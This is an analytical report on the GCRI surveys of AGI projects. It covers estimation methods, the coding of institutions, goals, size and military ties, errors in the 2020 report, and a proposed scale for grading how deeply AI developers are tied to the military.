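Take an invented example in which Ana and Ben each search for AGI projects without seeing the other's results. Each finds 40, and 25 projects are on both lists. Ben has therefore found 25 of Ana's 40, or 62.5%. If he has found the same share of all projects, his 40 are 62.5% of the total, and the total is 64. The general formula is

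*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *N* is the estimated total, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and *m* is the number of projects on both. Ana and Ben have found 55 different projects between them, so the estimate is that they have both missed about nine.

The method needs a fixed population, so no project should start or stop between the searches. It also assumes that a project on Ana's list is no more likely than any other to be on Ben's. This second assumption is a serious problem for AGI projects, because DeepMind is much easier to find than a programmer with a page on GitHub. Suppose there are 100 projects. Ana and Ben are both certain to find the 20 famous ones, and each has a one-in-four chance of finding each of the other 80. On average, each will find 40 projects, 20 famous and 20 obscure, and their lists will share 25, the 20 famous ones and five obscure ones. These are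 the same numbers as before, so the formula again gives 64, although the true total is 100.

The two GCRI surveys cannot provide even this kind of estimate, because the 2020 team started from the 2017 list. All 45 projects on the earlier list were bound to be on the corrected one, so the overlap had to be 45. The formula gives 45 × 70 / 45 = 70, which implies that no projects were missing, and it would have implied the same however many projects the team had found.

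A future survey could avoid this with modest extra effort by having one researcher search from scratch, using the inclusion rule but without seeing the existing list. Separate estimates for large and small projects, and for companies and universities, would reduce the error from mixing famous projects with obscure ones.

Another approach would be to record every source in which each project appears. The 2020 report lists only one source for each new find, so readers cannot tell how many of the Crunchbase companies were also on GitHub. Even with that information, the simple formula would work poorly for these two sites, because Crunchbase mainly attracts start-ups looking for investors and GitHub attracts programmers who share their code. Few projects would be on both, which would make the estimated total too high. No combination of public sources would help with projects in complete stealth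 mode, since they appear in none of them.

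## Recording who runs a project, where, how large it is and for what goal

Coders record seven attributes of each listed project, and the table gives the rules and the 2020 results for five of them. A humanitarian goal is to build AGI that benefits humanity as a whole. An intellectual goal is to advance knowledge, or to build AGI as an achievement in itself. A transhumanist goal is to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI.

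| Attribute | Coding rule | 2020 result |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Legal form of the host, with up to two types per project | 39 private companies, 15 academic, 7 with no institution, 6 listed companies, 6 nonprofits, 3 government |
| Country | Where the leadership is, with formal partners listed separately | 32 led from the US, 5 from China, 4 from the UK; 37 countries in all |
| Source code | Open if anyone can download some AGI-related code | 33 open, 5 on request, 34 closed |
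| Size | Approximate full-time staff working on AGI, adjusted for other evidence | 30 small, 23 small-medium, 13 medium, 2 medium-large, 4 large |
| Stated goal | Explicit statements by the project or its staff | 38 humanitarian, 26 intellectual, 5 transhumanist, 3 each for profit, ecosystems and animal welfare; 18 unspecified |

The figures for institutions and goals add up to more than 72 because some projects have more than one of each.

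### Institutions

Legal form is easy to check but a poor guide to who funds or controls a project. Only three projects count as governmental. Two belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the other is FLOWERS, a robotics project that a French state institute runs with a public college. The Human Brain Project counts as academic because a Swiss university leads it, although the European Commission had committed $1 billion to it over ten years. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that this count understates government involvement, since many other projects receive public money.

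OpenAI shows the problem with recording control. The coders classed it as both a nonprofit and a private company, because in 2019 it had set up a capped-profit company under its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that company into a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit foundation kept control but owned about 26% of it, slightly less than Microsoft's share. The 2020 rule would give OpenAI the same two labels before and after this change.

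### Countries

The rule for lead countries works fairly well, but the count of partner countries depends heavily on how a project presents itself. Coders counted a partner only if the project's website or another key document formally recognised it. ACT-R's website lists 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries, but the list mixes current and past collaborators, so the coders gave ACT-R no partner countries. The Human Brain Project has a formal list of partners, and the coders credited it with 18 countries.

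Six of the survey's 37 countries (Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain) are included only because of the Human Brain Project. Counting informal collaborations would have added other countries, among which Fitzgerald and colleagues mention Mexico, Morocco and Zimbabwe. The total of 37 is therefore a weak measure of how far AGI research had spread.

The concentration of projects in the United States and its allies is a more reliable finding. The United States, the other NATO members of the time, Australia and Japan led 49 of the 72 projects, or 68%. Most of the larger projects were also in the United States or an allied country, but two of the four largest were in Switzerland, which is neutral. Baum wrote in 2017 that all the larger projects were in these countries, and the 2020 report says "most" in one sentence and "all" in the next.

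### Open code

A project counted as having open code if it had published any code related to its AGI work. OpenAI therefore counts as open, even though it launched GPT-3 as an online service and kept the model private in June 2020, just as the survey team began collecting data. Intelligent Artifacts, an American company, also counts as open, although users need an account to reach its AGI platform.

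The five projects that shared code only on request had different reasons for doing so. Big Mother, a British nonprofit, and Drayker, a Brazilian project, hoped to build a community of members. The company behind Cyc, a commercial system that dates from 1984, had offered a free version from 2001 to 2017 but now wanted paying customers.

For large language models, code matters less than weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without paying to train it. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, usually without the training data. A new survey would need separate entries for code, weights and data.

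### Stated goals

Coders ignored the context of a statement and anything a parent organisation had said, so they recorded profit as a goal for only three projects, although companies hosted 45. Nobody in the survey stated a goal of military advantage or of personal benefit for the builders, two possibilities that earlier writers had raised.

A vague statement of purpose was enough for a project to be labelled humanitarian. Graphen received the label for wanting to use AI to "make an impact in real life!" and Prome, another small American company, for a blog post about wanting to "push humanity forward". OpenAI received it for a much more specific aim, to spread the benefits of AGI as widely and evenly as possible. Fitzgerald and colleagues advise readers to treat the results on goals more loosely than the others, which seems right.

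They also suggest that a modest consensus on humanitarian goals could make projects less inclined to compete. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would mean low enmity. But enmity depends on how much a team minds a rival succeeding, and two teams that both want to benefit humanity may not trust each other to do it. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that one may also care most about prosperity and the other about freedom. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023. All three companies say they want AI to be good for humanity, but they compete fiercely.

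### The three clusters

Fitzgerald and colleagues arranged the projects in a diagram by institution, goal and engagement on safety, and saw three clusters:

- companies with humanitarian goals that engaged with safety, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and GoodAI
- academic projects with intellectual goals that did not engage with safety, such as ACT-R and Soar
- mostly small companies with a variety of goals that did not engage with safety, such as Astrum

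"Engaged" here covers both active and moderate engagement. The team did not test the clusters statistically, and a count of the individual entries shows a less clear-cut pattern.

The figures support a link between the type of institution running a project and its goals. Of the 45 company projects, 26 stated humanitarian goals, and 12 of the 15 academic projects stated intellectual ones. The link with safety is much weaker. Twenty of the company projects were engaged on safety (44%), compared with six of the academic ones (40%). Academic projects were more likely to be actively engaged, at five of 15 (33%) compared with ten of 45 company projects (22%). This is hard to reconcile with the report's conclusion that academic projects in particular had done little about safety.

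The wider search probably explains much of the discrepancy. Six of the 16 company projects already on the 2017 list were active on safety in 2020, compared with only four of the 29 that the 2020 team added. Baum found in 2017 that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety, and the 2020 report repeats this finding even though it doesn't hold for the 2020 list.

Small size also does little to distinguish the companies that ignored safety from those that engaged with it. Of the 25 company projects that did not engage with safety, 19 (76%) were in the two smallest size categories, compared with 13 of the 20 that did (65%). The clusters describe some typical projects reasonably well, but the kind of institution that hosts a project is not a reliable guide to the project's attitude to safety.

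### Size as a measure of capability

A small project has roughly five or fewer full-time staff, and a large one has 50 or more. Coders also considered part-time staff, funding, publications and "AGI accomplishments", so the size categories include some judgement of progress. For groups with mixed work, they counted only the AGI work. Microsoft Research AI had more than 100 researchers but was classed as medium-large (30 to 50 staff) because much of their work was not about AGI.

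Staff were spread unevenly across projects, which a count of projects does not show. If each of the four projects in the top size category had 100 staff, and every other project had the midpoint of its range, the field would have had about 1,080 full-time staff, with 37% of them in those four projects. The real share was probably higher, because the largest teams had more than 100 people.

The later history of those four projects shows how poorly size can predict capability. DeepMind and OpenAI went on to lead the field. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain in 2024, and neither had produced anything close to an AGI. They had plenty of people and money, but they were simulating brains, which turned out to be a much slower route to general AI than training large neural networks, if it is a route at all. Fitzgerald and colleagues had cautioned against using size as a proxy for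 capability, and had pointed out that a small, underfunded group might get lucky and build AGI first. They thought size was useful for other purposes, such as judging a project's influence on the job market or its potential for lobbying.

The top category is now too broad to be useful. Fortune (2026), citing a *Financial Times* report based on two unnamed people, put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March 2026, with plans to reach about 8,000. The March figure is 90 times the threshold for a large project and about four times the rough total above for all 72 projects in 2020. However, it includes sales and product development staff, whom the 2020 rule would leave out. OpenAI's commercial products come out of its AGI research, so it is difficult to decide whom to count, and two careful survey coders could easily disagree by a thousand people.

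Computing power is a more relevant measure of size for projects building today's systems. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. But this capacity also runs ChatGPT, so the total does not show how much was available for research.

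Spending figures can also mislead when they cover different things. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, around $5 billion of it on research and development. Most of the research money went on experiments and other work rather than the final training of released models. DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, but this covered only the final run, not earlier research and experiments. Comparing that figure with OpenAI's $5 billion would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two companies.

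A new survey should therefore record staff, compute and research spending separately, with a date and a definition for each. Compute and test results are the most relevant to questions about a race, because they help show how close the leading developers are. Staff and total spending are better for questions about political influence.

### Mistakes to watch for when reusing the figures

The individual project entries add up to the report's headline totals for all five attributes. The surrounding text is less reliable:

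- The number of projects with China as a partner country rose from three to four, which the report calls "a decrease".
- The report describes WILLIAM, a Ukrainian project, as a corporate project that rejects profit, but its entry classes it as a nonprofit.
- The list of projects places Susaro near Cambridge in England, but its entry gives the United States as the lead country.
- The introduction to the entries gives Leabra, an American academic project, as an example of moderate engagement on safety, but its own entry has it as active.

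None of these slips changes a main finding. The one about China matters most because it states a trend backwards in an argument about rivalry with the United States. Recalculating a figure from the entries is safer than quoting a trend from the text.

Comparing the 2017 and 2020 papers directly is also risky. Fitzgerald and colleagues changed 46 codings between the two editions. Of these, 22 reflected real changes in the projects, 18 came from new coding rules and six corrected errors or oversights. All ten changes in recorded size came from the new rules, so a project listed as smaller in 2020 may not have shrunk.

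### How the policy conclusions of 2020 have fared

The 2020 report's conclusion that companies would be the main concern of AGI policy has held up best. All ten of the later developers examined above are companies or parts of companies, so university review boards, which Fitzgerald and colleagues thought still had a significant role, could not oversee any of them. The 2020 report also uses a helpful idea from the 2017 survey, the "synergy" between profit and AGI research that arises when long-term research pays off in the short term, but found only hints of it. Now, Fortune reports, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are competing to sell AI coding assistants to businesses. Strong synergy gives companies a reason to do more research and to resist rules that would slow it down.

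Fitzgerald and colleagues also suggested that policymakers might focus on the larger projects, and lawmakers have since done so. The European Union places extra duties on models above its compute threshold, and a California law of 2025 uses compute and company revenue to determine which developers face its strictest requirements, but neither uses staff numbers.

The expectation that governments would mainly be regulators has proved only partly correct. Governments have regulated AI, and none of the ten developers is a state laboratory, but governments have also promoted the industry. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a government programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, a privately financed plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. The absence of large state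 projects in 2020 was not good evidence that governments would stay out of the field.

Seven of the ten later developers are based wholly in the United States, Britain or France, Safe Superintelligence is split between the United States and Israel, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese. The concentration that the survey found therefore persists among large developers, but it has not made common policy as easy as the survey team hoped. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that France and China signed. Any agreement among the allies would also not bind the two Chinese developers.

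Fitzgerald and colleagues had too little evidence for their most doubtful conclusion, which suggested that the relationship between the United States and China was more cooperative than competitive. They based it on six of the nine projects with a presence in China also having one in the United States (AIBrain, Baidu Research, Graphen, OpenCog, SingularityNET and Tencent AI Lab). Baidu's link was an office in California, Tencent's was one in Seattle, and AIBrain was a Californian company with an office in Shenzhen. Companies open foreign offices to hire people and find customers, even in countries their own government regards as rivals. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, so two of the six links depended largely on one person. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and began restricting American investment in Chinese AI in January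 2025.

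## Classifying military ties from public records

Fitzgerald and colleagues found military connections at nine of the 72 projects in their 2020 survey. They coded two as having none and the other 61 (85%) as unspecified, meaning they could not tell from public sources whether a connection existed.

### The coding rule

Under the 2020 rule, a project is a "yes" if it is based in a military organisation, receives military funding or collaborates with a military in any other way. It is a "no" only if it states that it does not collaborate with militaries. All other projects are "unspecified". Any identifiable link is enough for a "yes", however limited, even if the joint work has nothing to do with AGI. The team wanted to cover every kind of relationship between militaries and AGI projects, not only weapons development. They also thought a broad definition would be more informative because they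 found so few ties. The drawback is that a small university grant and a large defence contract receive the same code.

To find ties, the coders ran keyword searches on project websites and the wider internet. They also read the acknowledgements in recent papers, where academics name their funders. For DeepMind and CommAI, which belong to Google and Facebook, they searched the Federal Procurement Data System, the US government's public database of contracts, for each parent company's contracts with the Department of Defense. They found extensive contracts for Google and apparently none for Facebook.

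These sources work best for American universities. Companies publish fewer papers, so there are fewer acknowledgements to check. The procurement database covers only the United States and leaves out research grants and classified contracts, and a subcontractor may not appear under its own name. Seven of the nine projects with ties are American, probably in part because American ties are the easiest to find.

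The 2017 rule for "no" was looser because Baum also used that code when he could scan an entire project and found no link. The 2020 team thought such scans were too difficult and dropped this option, so two Swedish projects, Animats and Alice in Wonderland, moved from "no" to "unspecified".

The stricter rule is safer because a scan covers only what a project has published, but it discards information that a separate code for "searched thoroughly, nothing found" would have kept. Eleven of the 61 unspecified entries include a note on military ties, such as that FLOWERS, a French robotics project, gets its funding mainly from government science foundations. The other 50 have no note, so a reader cannot tell how much the coders looked at.

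### The nine projects with ties

| Project | Country | Evidence in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | United States | Office of Naval Research funding; five military bodies on its list of collaborators |
| CLARION | United States | Funding from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute |
| Leabra | United States | Funding from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Laboratory |
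| LIDA | United States | An earlier project, IDA, that the Navy funded and used |
| Sigma | United States | Funding from the Army, the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research |
| China Brain Project | China | Partnership with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences |
| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | China | A paper written jointly with the same academy |
| Cyc | United States | A $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military |
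| Soar | United States | A spin-off company, SoarTech, that works for military research laboratories |

ACT-R, CLARION, Leabra, LIDA and Sigma are university projects whose military ties are mainly research funding. The Office of Naval Research supported all five. Fitzgerald and colleagues also mention the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious new technology, as a typical funder, but in the entries for these nine projects it appears only as a customer of SoarTech.

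The survey dates the two Chinese projects' military ties to after 2017 because the evidence of those ties appeared in 2018. A paper published in 2018 usually reports work that began earlier, so the ties may already have existed when Baum made his list.

Cyc and Soar are the main exceptions to the pattern of basic research. SoarTech heavily advertises military applications on its website. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the applications of both projects as "largely tactical", meaning they would improve what armed forces can already do without transforming warfare.

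None of the nine projects is based in a military organisation. The 2017 list included one such project, DSO-CA, at Singapore's main defence research agency, but the project became inactive after its leader left.

The 2020 report counts ten projects with ties in 2017 but names only nine. The missing one appears to be Cyc, whose entry records no change in its military coding between the two editions. Including Cyc also reconciles the 2017 count with the 2020 count of nine, since three of the ten had become inactive by 2020 (DSO-CA, Icarus and SNePS) and the two Chinese projects had joined the list.

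The report lists this fall from ten to nine among its trends, though one project is too small a change to mean much. If the Chinese ties began before 2018, the 2017 total was 12 and the fall was three, entirely because projects ended rather than because any gave up its military ties.

### Similar evidence, different codes

The rule sets no time limit on a tie, and the coders treated old ties inconsistently. They marked LIDA as "yes" because of IDA, a past project that the US Navy used to assign jobs. The Robot Brain Project began while its leader, Brandon Rohrer, was at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, but the coders judged that this link was no longer active and left the project as "unspecified".

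The evidence for ACT-R and Cyc is also old. For ACT-R's Navy funding, the coders cite a 2016 paper, although the survey included only projects that showed activity between 2018 and 2020. They also cite the ACT-R website's list of collaborators, which mixes current and past ones. They had rejected the same list as evidence for partner countries. For Cyc's terrorism contract, they cite only a 2005 paper and an undated web page.

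A three-year limit on ties would match the survey's rule on activity. It would remove LIDA, and it would also remove ACT-R and Cyc unless newer evidence turned up. That could leave only six projects with ties.

The coders also departed from the report's stated policy of not counting limited participation, such as co-authorship, for any of the attributes. They gave the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence a military connection because of one joint paper. This fits the broad definition of a tie, but it means that co-authorship counted for military connections and generally not for partner countries.

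The coders did not count some weak military links. A student at the Air Force Institute of Technology used HTM, an American open-source project, in a 2008 thesis. The coders left HTM as unspecified, which seems right, since anyone can use open-source code without the project's involvement. Intelligent Artifacts, an American company, is also listed as unspecified, although it had a partnership with Sikorsky, which makes military helicopters. The definition covers links to militaries but does not mention arms manufacturers, so a project could work only for an arms manufacturer without meeting it.

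AERA and OpenCog had both criticised military AI but received different codes. AERA's leader, Kristinn Thórisson, did so in the ethics policy of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, the project's partner. The coders read this as openly rejecting military connections and recorded "no". OpenCog had expressed concern about military AGI, and its leader, Ben Goertzel, had done the same on Twitter, but the coders recorded "unspecified". The distinction is defensible because someone can worry about military AGI and still accept a military grant. But AERA's entry mentions only criticism, so a reader must check the policy to see whether it also rules out military work.

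The other "no" is the Human Brain Project. That is a reasonable judgement about the project itself, because its money came from the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, which was restricted to civil purposes. But the restriction was a condition of the grant, not a statement by the project that it avoids militaries. We can also infer little from it about what the project's 140 participating institutions did with other money.

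The coders classified DeepMind's military ties as unspecified because they did not count Google's defence contracts. DeepMind researchers had pledged in 2018 not to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but that is only one kind of military work, so the pledge was not enough to classify DeepMind as having no military ties. Similarly, Uber was working with the US Army Research Laboratory on a flying taxi service, but the coders found no military contracts at Uber AI Labs itself.

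If a parent company's ties counted, DeepMind and Uber AI Labs would be a "yes", as would Microsoft Research AI, since Microsoft sells software and computing services to the US military. The total would rise from nine to 12. The same evidence could support any figure from six to 12, depending on how a survey treats old ties and parent companies.

The 2020 coding also lists OpenAI's military ties as "unspecified", with no note on the subject. OpenAI has since taken on work for the US Department of Defense. The coding was not wrong, but a reader could easily have mistaken "unspecified" for "no".

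### Worst-case bounds

One way to handle the unspecified cases is to work out the lowest and highest share of projects that could have had ties. Suppose a survey of *N* projects has *y* coded "yes" and *u* unspecified. If none of the unspecified projects has a tie, the share is *y*/*N*. If all of them do, it is (*y* + *u*)/*N*. These are the worst-case bounds, and for the 2020 survey they are

9/72 = 12.5% and (9 + 61)/72 = 70/72 ≈ 97%.

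If the "yes" and "no" codes are correct, the true share for the listed projects must lie between the lower and upper bounds. The gap between the bounds equals the unspecified share, which here is 61/72, or about 85 percentage points.

Nine of the 11 projects with a definite code (82%) had military ties. Leaving out the unspecified cases in this way gives a much more precise but misleading figure, because the 11 are not a fair sample of the 72. A single grant is enough for a "yes", while a "no" requires a project to have publicly ruled out military work, which few have reason to do.

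The bounds are more useful for some groups than for the whole list. The groups in the table overlap, and the counts come from the individual entries.

| Group | Projects | Yes | No | Unspecified | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 9 | 2 | 61 | 12.5% | 97% |
| Academic | 15 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 40% | 87% |
| Academic, led from the US | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 75% | 100% |
| Company | 45 | 2 | 0 | 43 | 4% | 100% |
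| Led from China | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 40% | 100% |
| Four largest | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 75% |

The firmest result is that at least three-quarters of the American academic projects had a military tie. The only two whose ties were unspecified, NARS and ANSNA, are both at Temple University. The data show almost nothing about the military ties of companies, which host most of the projects. They show no more about the largest projects, including DeepMind and OpenAI, which a policymaker would probably most want to know about.

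Extra assumptions can narrow the range. Fitzgerald and colleagues think that many of the 61 unspecified projects probably have no military connections, because they do not work on military applications and are not based at institutions that tend to have them, such as US universities. This is plausible for a one-person project on GitHub. If none of the 29 unspecified projects in the smallest size category had military ties, the upper bound would fall to 41/72, or 57%. Lowering it much further would require assuming that larger companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI had no ties, which is harder to defend without evidence.

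The bounds are also too far apart to establish much about change over time. For the corrected 2017 list, which has ten "yes" codes and two "no" codes among 70 projects, they are 14% and 97%. The 2020 range is nearly the same, so the true share could have risen or fallen considerably between the two years.

### Whether any military was pursuing AGI for strategic purposes

Fitzgerald and colleagues infer from the nine ties that the public record indicates that "no military is currently pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes". They add that one or more militaries might be doing so, since such work could be classified.

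Eight of the nine projects with military ties say they want to advance knowledge, and the ninth, Cyc, states a humanitarian goal. The team concludes that these goals come from the projects and their host institutions rather than from the militaries, and takes this as another sign that military involvement is limited.

This argument is weak because the coders considered only what the projects said about their own goals, so a funder's purposes would not have shown up in the data. Academic projects also tend to state intellectual goals regardless of who funds them. Finding out why the Office of Naval Research funded work on cognitive architectures would require reading its calls for proposals and budget documents.

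The inference is more reliable for open military programmes than for secret ones. A survey can find a project at a defence laboratory if the laboratory publishes its work, as the 2017 listing of DSO-CA shows. A large open programme would also have to hire researchers and place contracts, which would probably leave traces, while a secret one might leave almost none.

When a survey finds no sign of a programme, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the survey was to detect it. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a secret programme exists, and that the survey would miss it 95% of the time. Finding nothing is then nearly worthless as evidence, and should lower the estimate only to about 9.5% (0.095/0.995). If the programme were open and the survey would miss it just 10% of the time, finding nothing would be good evidence, and the estimate should fall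 to about 1% (0.01/0.91).

Fitzgerald and colleagues also point out that a military with ambitious plans for AGI would have a strategic reason to hide them, and that the mundane research it funds openly could be groundwork for those plans. Their examples are µBRAIN and CREATE, two DARPA programmes on brain-inspired computing and autonomous systems. Neither programme has AGI as a stated goal.

The survey's inclusion rules also kept some military research out of the count. C-BRIC, a group of ten American universities partly funded by DARPA, was working on brain-inspired computing for autonomous systems such as drones. The survey excluded it because it was not explicitly about AGI. It also excluded IBM's brain-inspired TrueNorth chip, which DARPA had supported too, because it was hardware. A military that wanted AGI might well fund work of this kind, though neither project is evidence of a military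 AGI programme.

The wording in GCRI's online summary is easier to defend. Fitzgerald and colleagues say there only that the data show no indication of militaries pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, which describes what the search found without claiming to know what militaries were doing. The survey started from AGI projects and looked for military ties. A more direct test would look for AGI work in defence budgets and research programmes.

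### Asking companies directly

Sending organisations a questionnaire can also reduce the number of unspecified cases. *Don't be evil?*, a 2019 report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, used this method to study technology companies and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human supervision. It covered 50 companies in 12 countries, from large technology and hardware companies to specialists in pattern recognition.

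PAX asked the companies about their activities and policies and did additional research of its own. According to Digital Watch's *New report looks at the role of tech companies*, the ranking was based on three criteria:

- whether the company develops technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons
- whether it works on relevant military projects
- whether it has committed not to contribute to the development of such weapons

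PAX rated seven companies as best practice, 22 as medium concern and 21 as high concern. Google was in the best-practice group. The Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* recounts that thousands of Google's workers had signed a letter against a Pentagon contract the previous year, and that the company then decided not to renew it. PAX rated Amazon, Microsoft and Intel as high concern.

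PAX's ratings and the AGI survey's codes measure different things. Google's defence contracts would make it a "yes" under the AGI survey's rule if the survey coded the company as a whole. PAX still gave Google its best rating because the company had promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it withdrew in 2025. The AGI survey coded DeepMind, a single laboratory inside Google, as unspecified. All three results can be correct, since the first concerns any military link across the company, the second a promise about weapons, and the third only DeepMind.

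The two methods also treat silence differently. The AGI survey classifies a company that says nothing as unspecified, while PAX's ranking counts the lack of a commitment against a company. *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, PAX's news release for the report, states in its headline that Amazon and Microsoft "won't say" whether they are building such weapons.

Counting silence against companies makes sense for a campaign, because it gives them a reason to answer. But it means that a rating of high concern is not evidence that a company builds autonomous weapons, and a company could improve its rating by publishing a policy without changing its products. The result also does not mean that 86% of all technology companies are a cause for concern, because PAX picked 50 that worked on relevant technology.

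A questionnaire for AGI projects could ask who had funded each project in the past three years, whether any funder or partner was military, and whether the answers also covered the parent company. Each definite answer would narrow the worst-case bounds on the share of projects with military ties by 1/72, or about 1.4 percentage points. If 30 of the 61 unspecified projects replied, with 25 reporting no ties and five reporting some, the range would shrink from 12.5–97% to 19–62.5%.

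The 31 projects that did not reply may differ from those that did. Projects with military ties might be less willing to answer, and a project with a classified contract might not be allowed to reveal it. The surveyor would therefore have to classify the 31 as unspecified and check the replies against funding records where possible.

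## Grading how deep a military tie goes

The 2020 survey coded nine of its 72 projects "yes" for military connections. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Microsoft would all get a "yes" under the same rule today, because each has supplied the US military or worked with an arms company on equipment for it. A survey would have to record how deep each tie goes to distinguish Meta, which offers defence users free models, from OpenAI, which has agreed to work on systems for stopping drones.

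### A scale with five levels

Contracts and usage policies already distinguish several kinds of military work, and the scale below turns those distinctions into levels. The scale is an illustration created for this report, and no published survey uses it.

1. **Basic research funding.** A military agency pays for research with no specific military use, as the Office of Naval Research did for ACT-R.
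2. **General office use.** Military staff use AI to draft, summarise or write code, as staff at any large employer might.
3. **Intelligence analysis.** AI helps analysts translate messages, search documents or find objects in images.
4. **Operational planning.** AI helps commanders or soldiers decide what to do in an operation, or helps them do it.
5. **Weapons.** AI forms part of a weapon, or helps someone design or aim one.

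A coder would record the highest level with public evidence, and say whether the evidence shows actual use, a plan, or only permission. A contract that permits work on weapons does not show that any took place. Each developer would also have entries for:

- **Route:** whether it deals with the military directly or through another company, such as a cloud provider.
- **Amount:** the money the government has committed, kept apart from the contract's ceiling, which is the most it could spend.
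- **Permitted uses:** what the contract or usage policy allows and forbids.

The levels measure how close the technology comes to the use of force, which is only loosely related to how much harm it does. A mistake in intelligence analysis can kill people, while a system at level 5 may only defend a base. Some work is also hard to grade. Offensive cyber operations, which break into or disrupt an opponent's computers, count as level 4 here, but someone who regards malicious code as a weapon would put them at level 5.

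### How the six developers came to work with the military

Microsoft has been a large military supplier for longer than the others. In 2021 the US Army gave it a contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years for headsets that show soldiers maps and other information in their field of view. Anduril, an American arms company, took over the contract in 2025. Microsoft also shares a 2022 Pentagon cloud-computing contract, worth up to $9 billion, with Google, Amazon and Oracle.

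Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, until its staff protested. In 2018 it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it replaced these exclusions in its AI principles with more general commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika argued in the announcement that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security.

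OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve systems that detect and stop hostile drones, which it presented as defensive work to protect troops. A coder grading OpenAI's military ties could not have determined from the wording of the weapons ban whether this work was allowed.

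Meta's terms for its Llama models also prohibited military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US government agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces. In May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced that they were jointly developing headsets for soldiers.

Anthropic reached the military mainly through other companies at first. In November 2024 it announced that Palantir and Amazon's cloud business would offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies.

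In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes them as two-year contracts. They covered, among other things, "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user.

The next large group of agreements concerned classified networks. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) lists eight companies in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow "lawful operational use". The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 May 2026 and notes that SpaceX now includes xAI. It also quotes one of the department's aims, to "augment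 warfighter decision-making", which belongs at level 4.

### The six developers on the scale

| Developer | Deepest tie with public evidence | Route | Amount | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Level 5: counter-drone systems with Anduril (announced December 2024) | Direct (June 2025) | $200 million ceiling, $2 million committed at signing (June 2025) | Lawful operational use (May 2026) |
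| Google | Level 4: decision support on classified networks (planned, May 2026) | Direct (July 2025) | $200 million ceiling (July 2025) | Lawful operational use (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Level 4: military operations (in use from 2024) | Through partners (November 2024), direct (July 2025), excluded (March 2026) | $200 million ceiling (July 2025) | Most military uses, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare (February 2026) |
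| xAI | Level 4: decision support on classified networks (planned, May 2026) | Direct (July 2025), as part of SpaceX (May 2026) | $200 million ceiling (July 2025) | Lawful operational use (May 2026) |
| Meta | Level 4: soldiers' headsets with Anduril (announced May 2025) | Through contractors (November 2024) | No public money for the headsets, according to Anduril (May 2025) | Military use by US agencies and their contractors (November 2024) |
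| Microsoft | Level 4: soldiers' headsets (contract of March 2021, transferred 2025) | Direct (March 2021) | $21.9 billion ceiling (March 2021) | Lawful operational use (May 2026) |

The order would change if coders accepted only evidence of use. Anthropic and Microsoft would stay at level 4, since the military had used Claude in operations and soldiers had tested Microsoft's headsets. Google would fall to level 3, based on its past work on Maven. OpenAI would lose its place at the top, because a partnership announcement does not show that anyone has used the resulting system.

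The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reports that the department already had OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools for use in "military scenarios" before May 2026, but this description is too vague to assign a level to either tie. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put xAI's model Grok on classified and unclassified networks. These plans show how widely the military meant to use Grok, but not what it would be used for.

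Anduril and Meta's headsets are a borderline case. The companies said the headsets would help soldiers control autonomous systems on the battlefield. If those systems carry weapons, a strict coder could put Meta at level 5.

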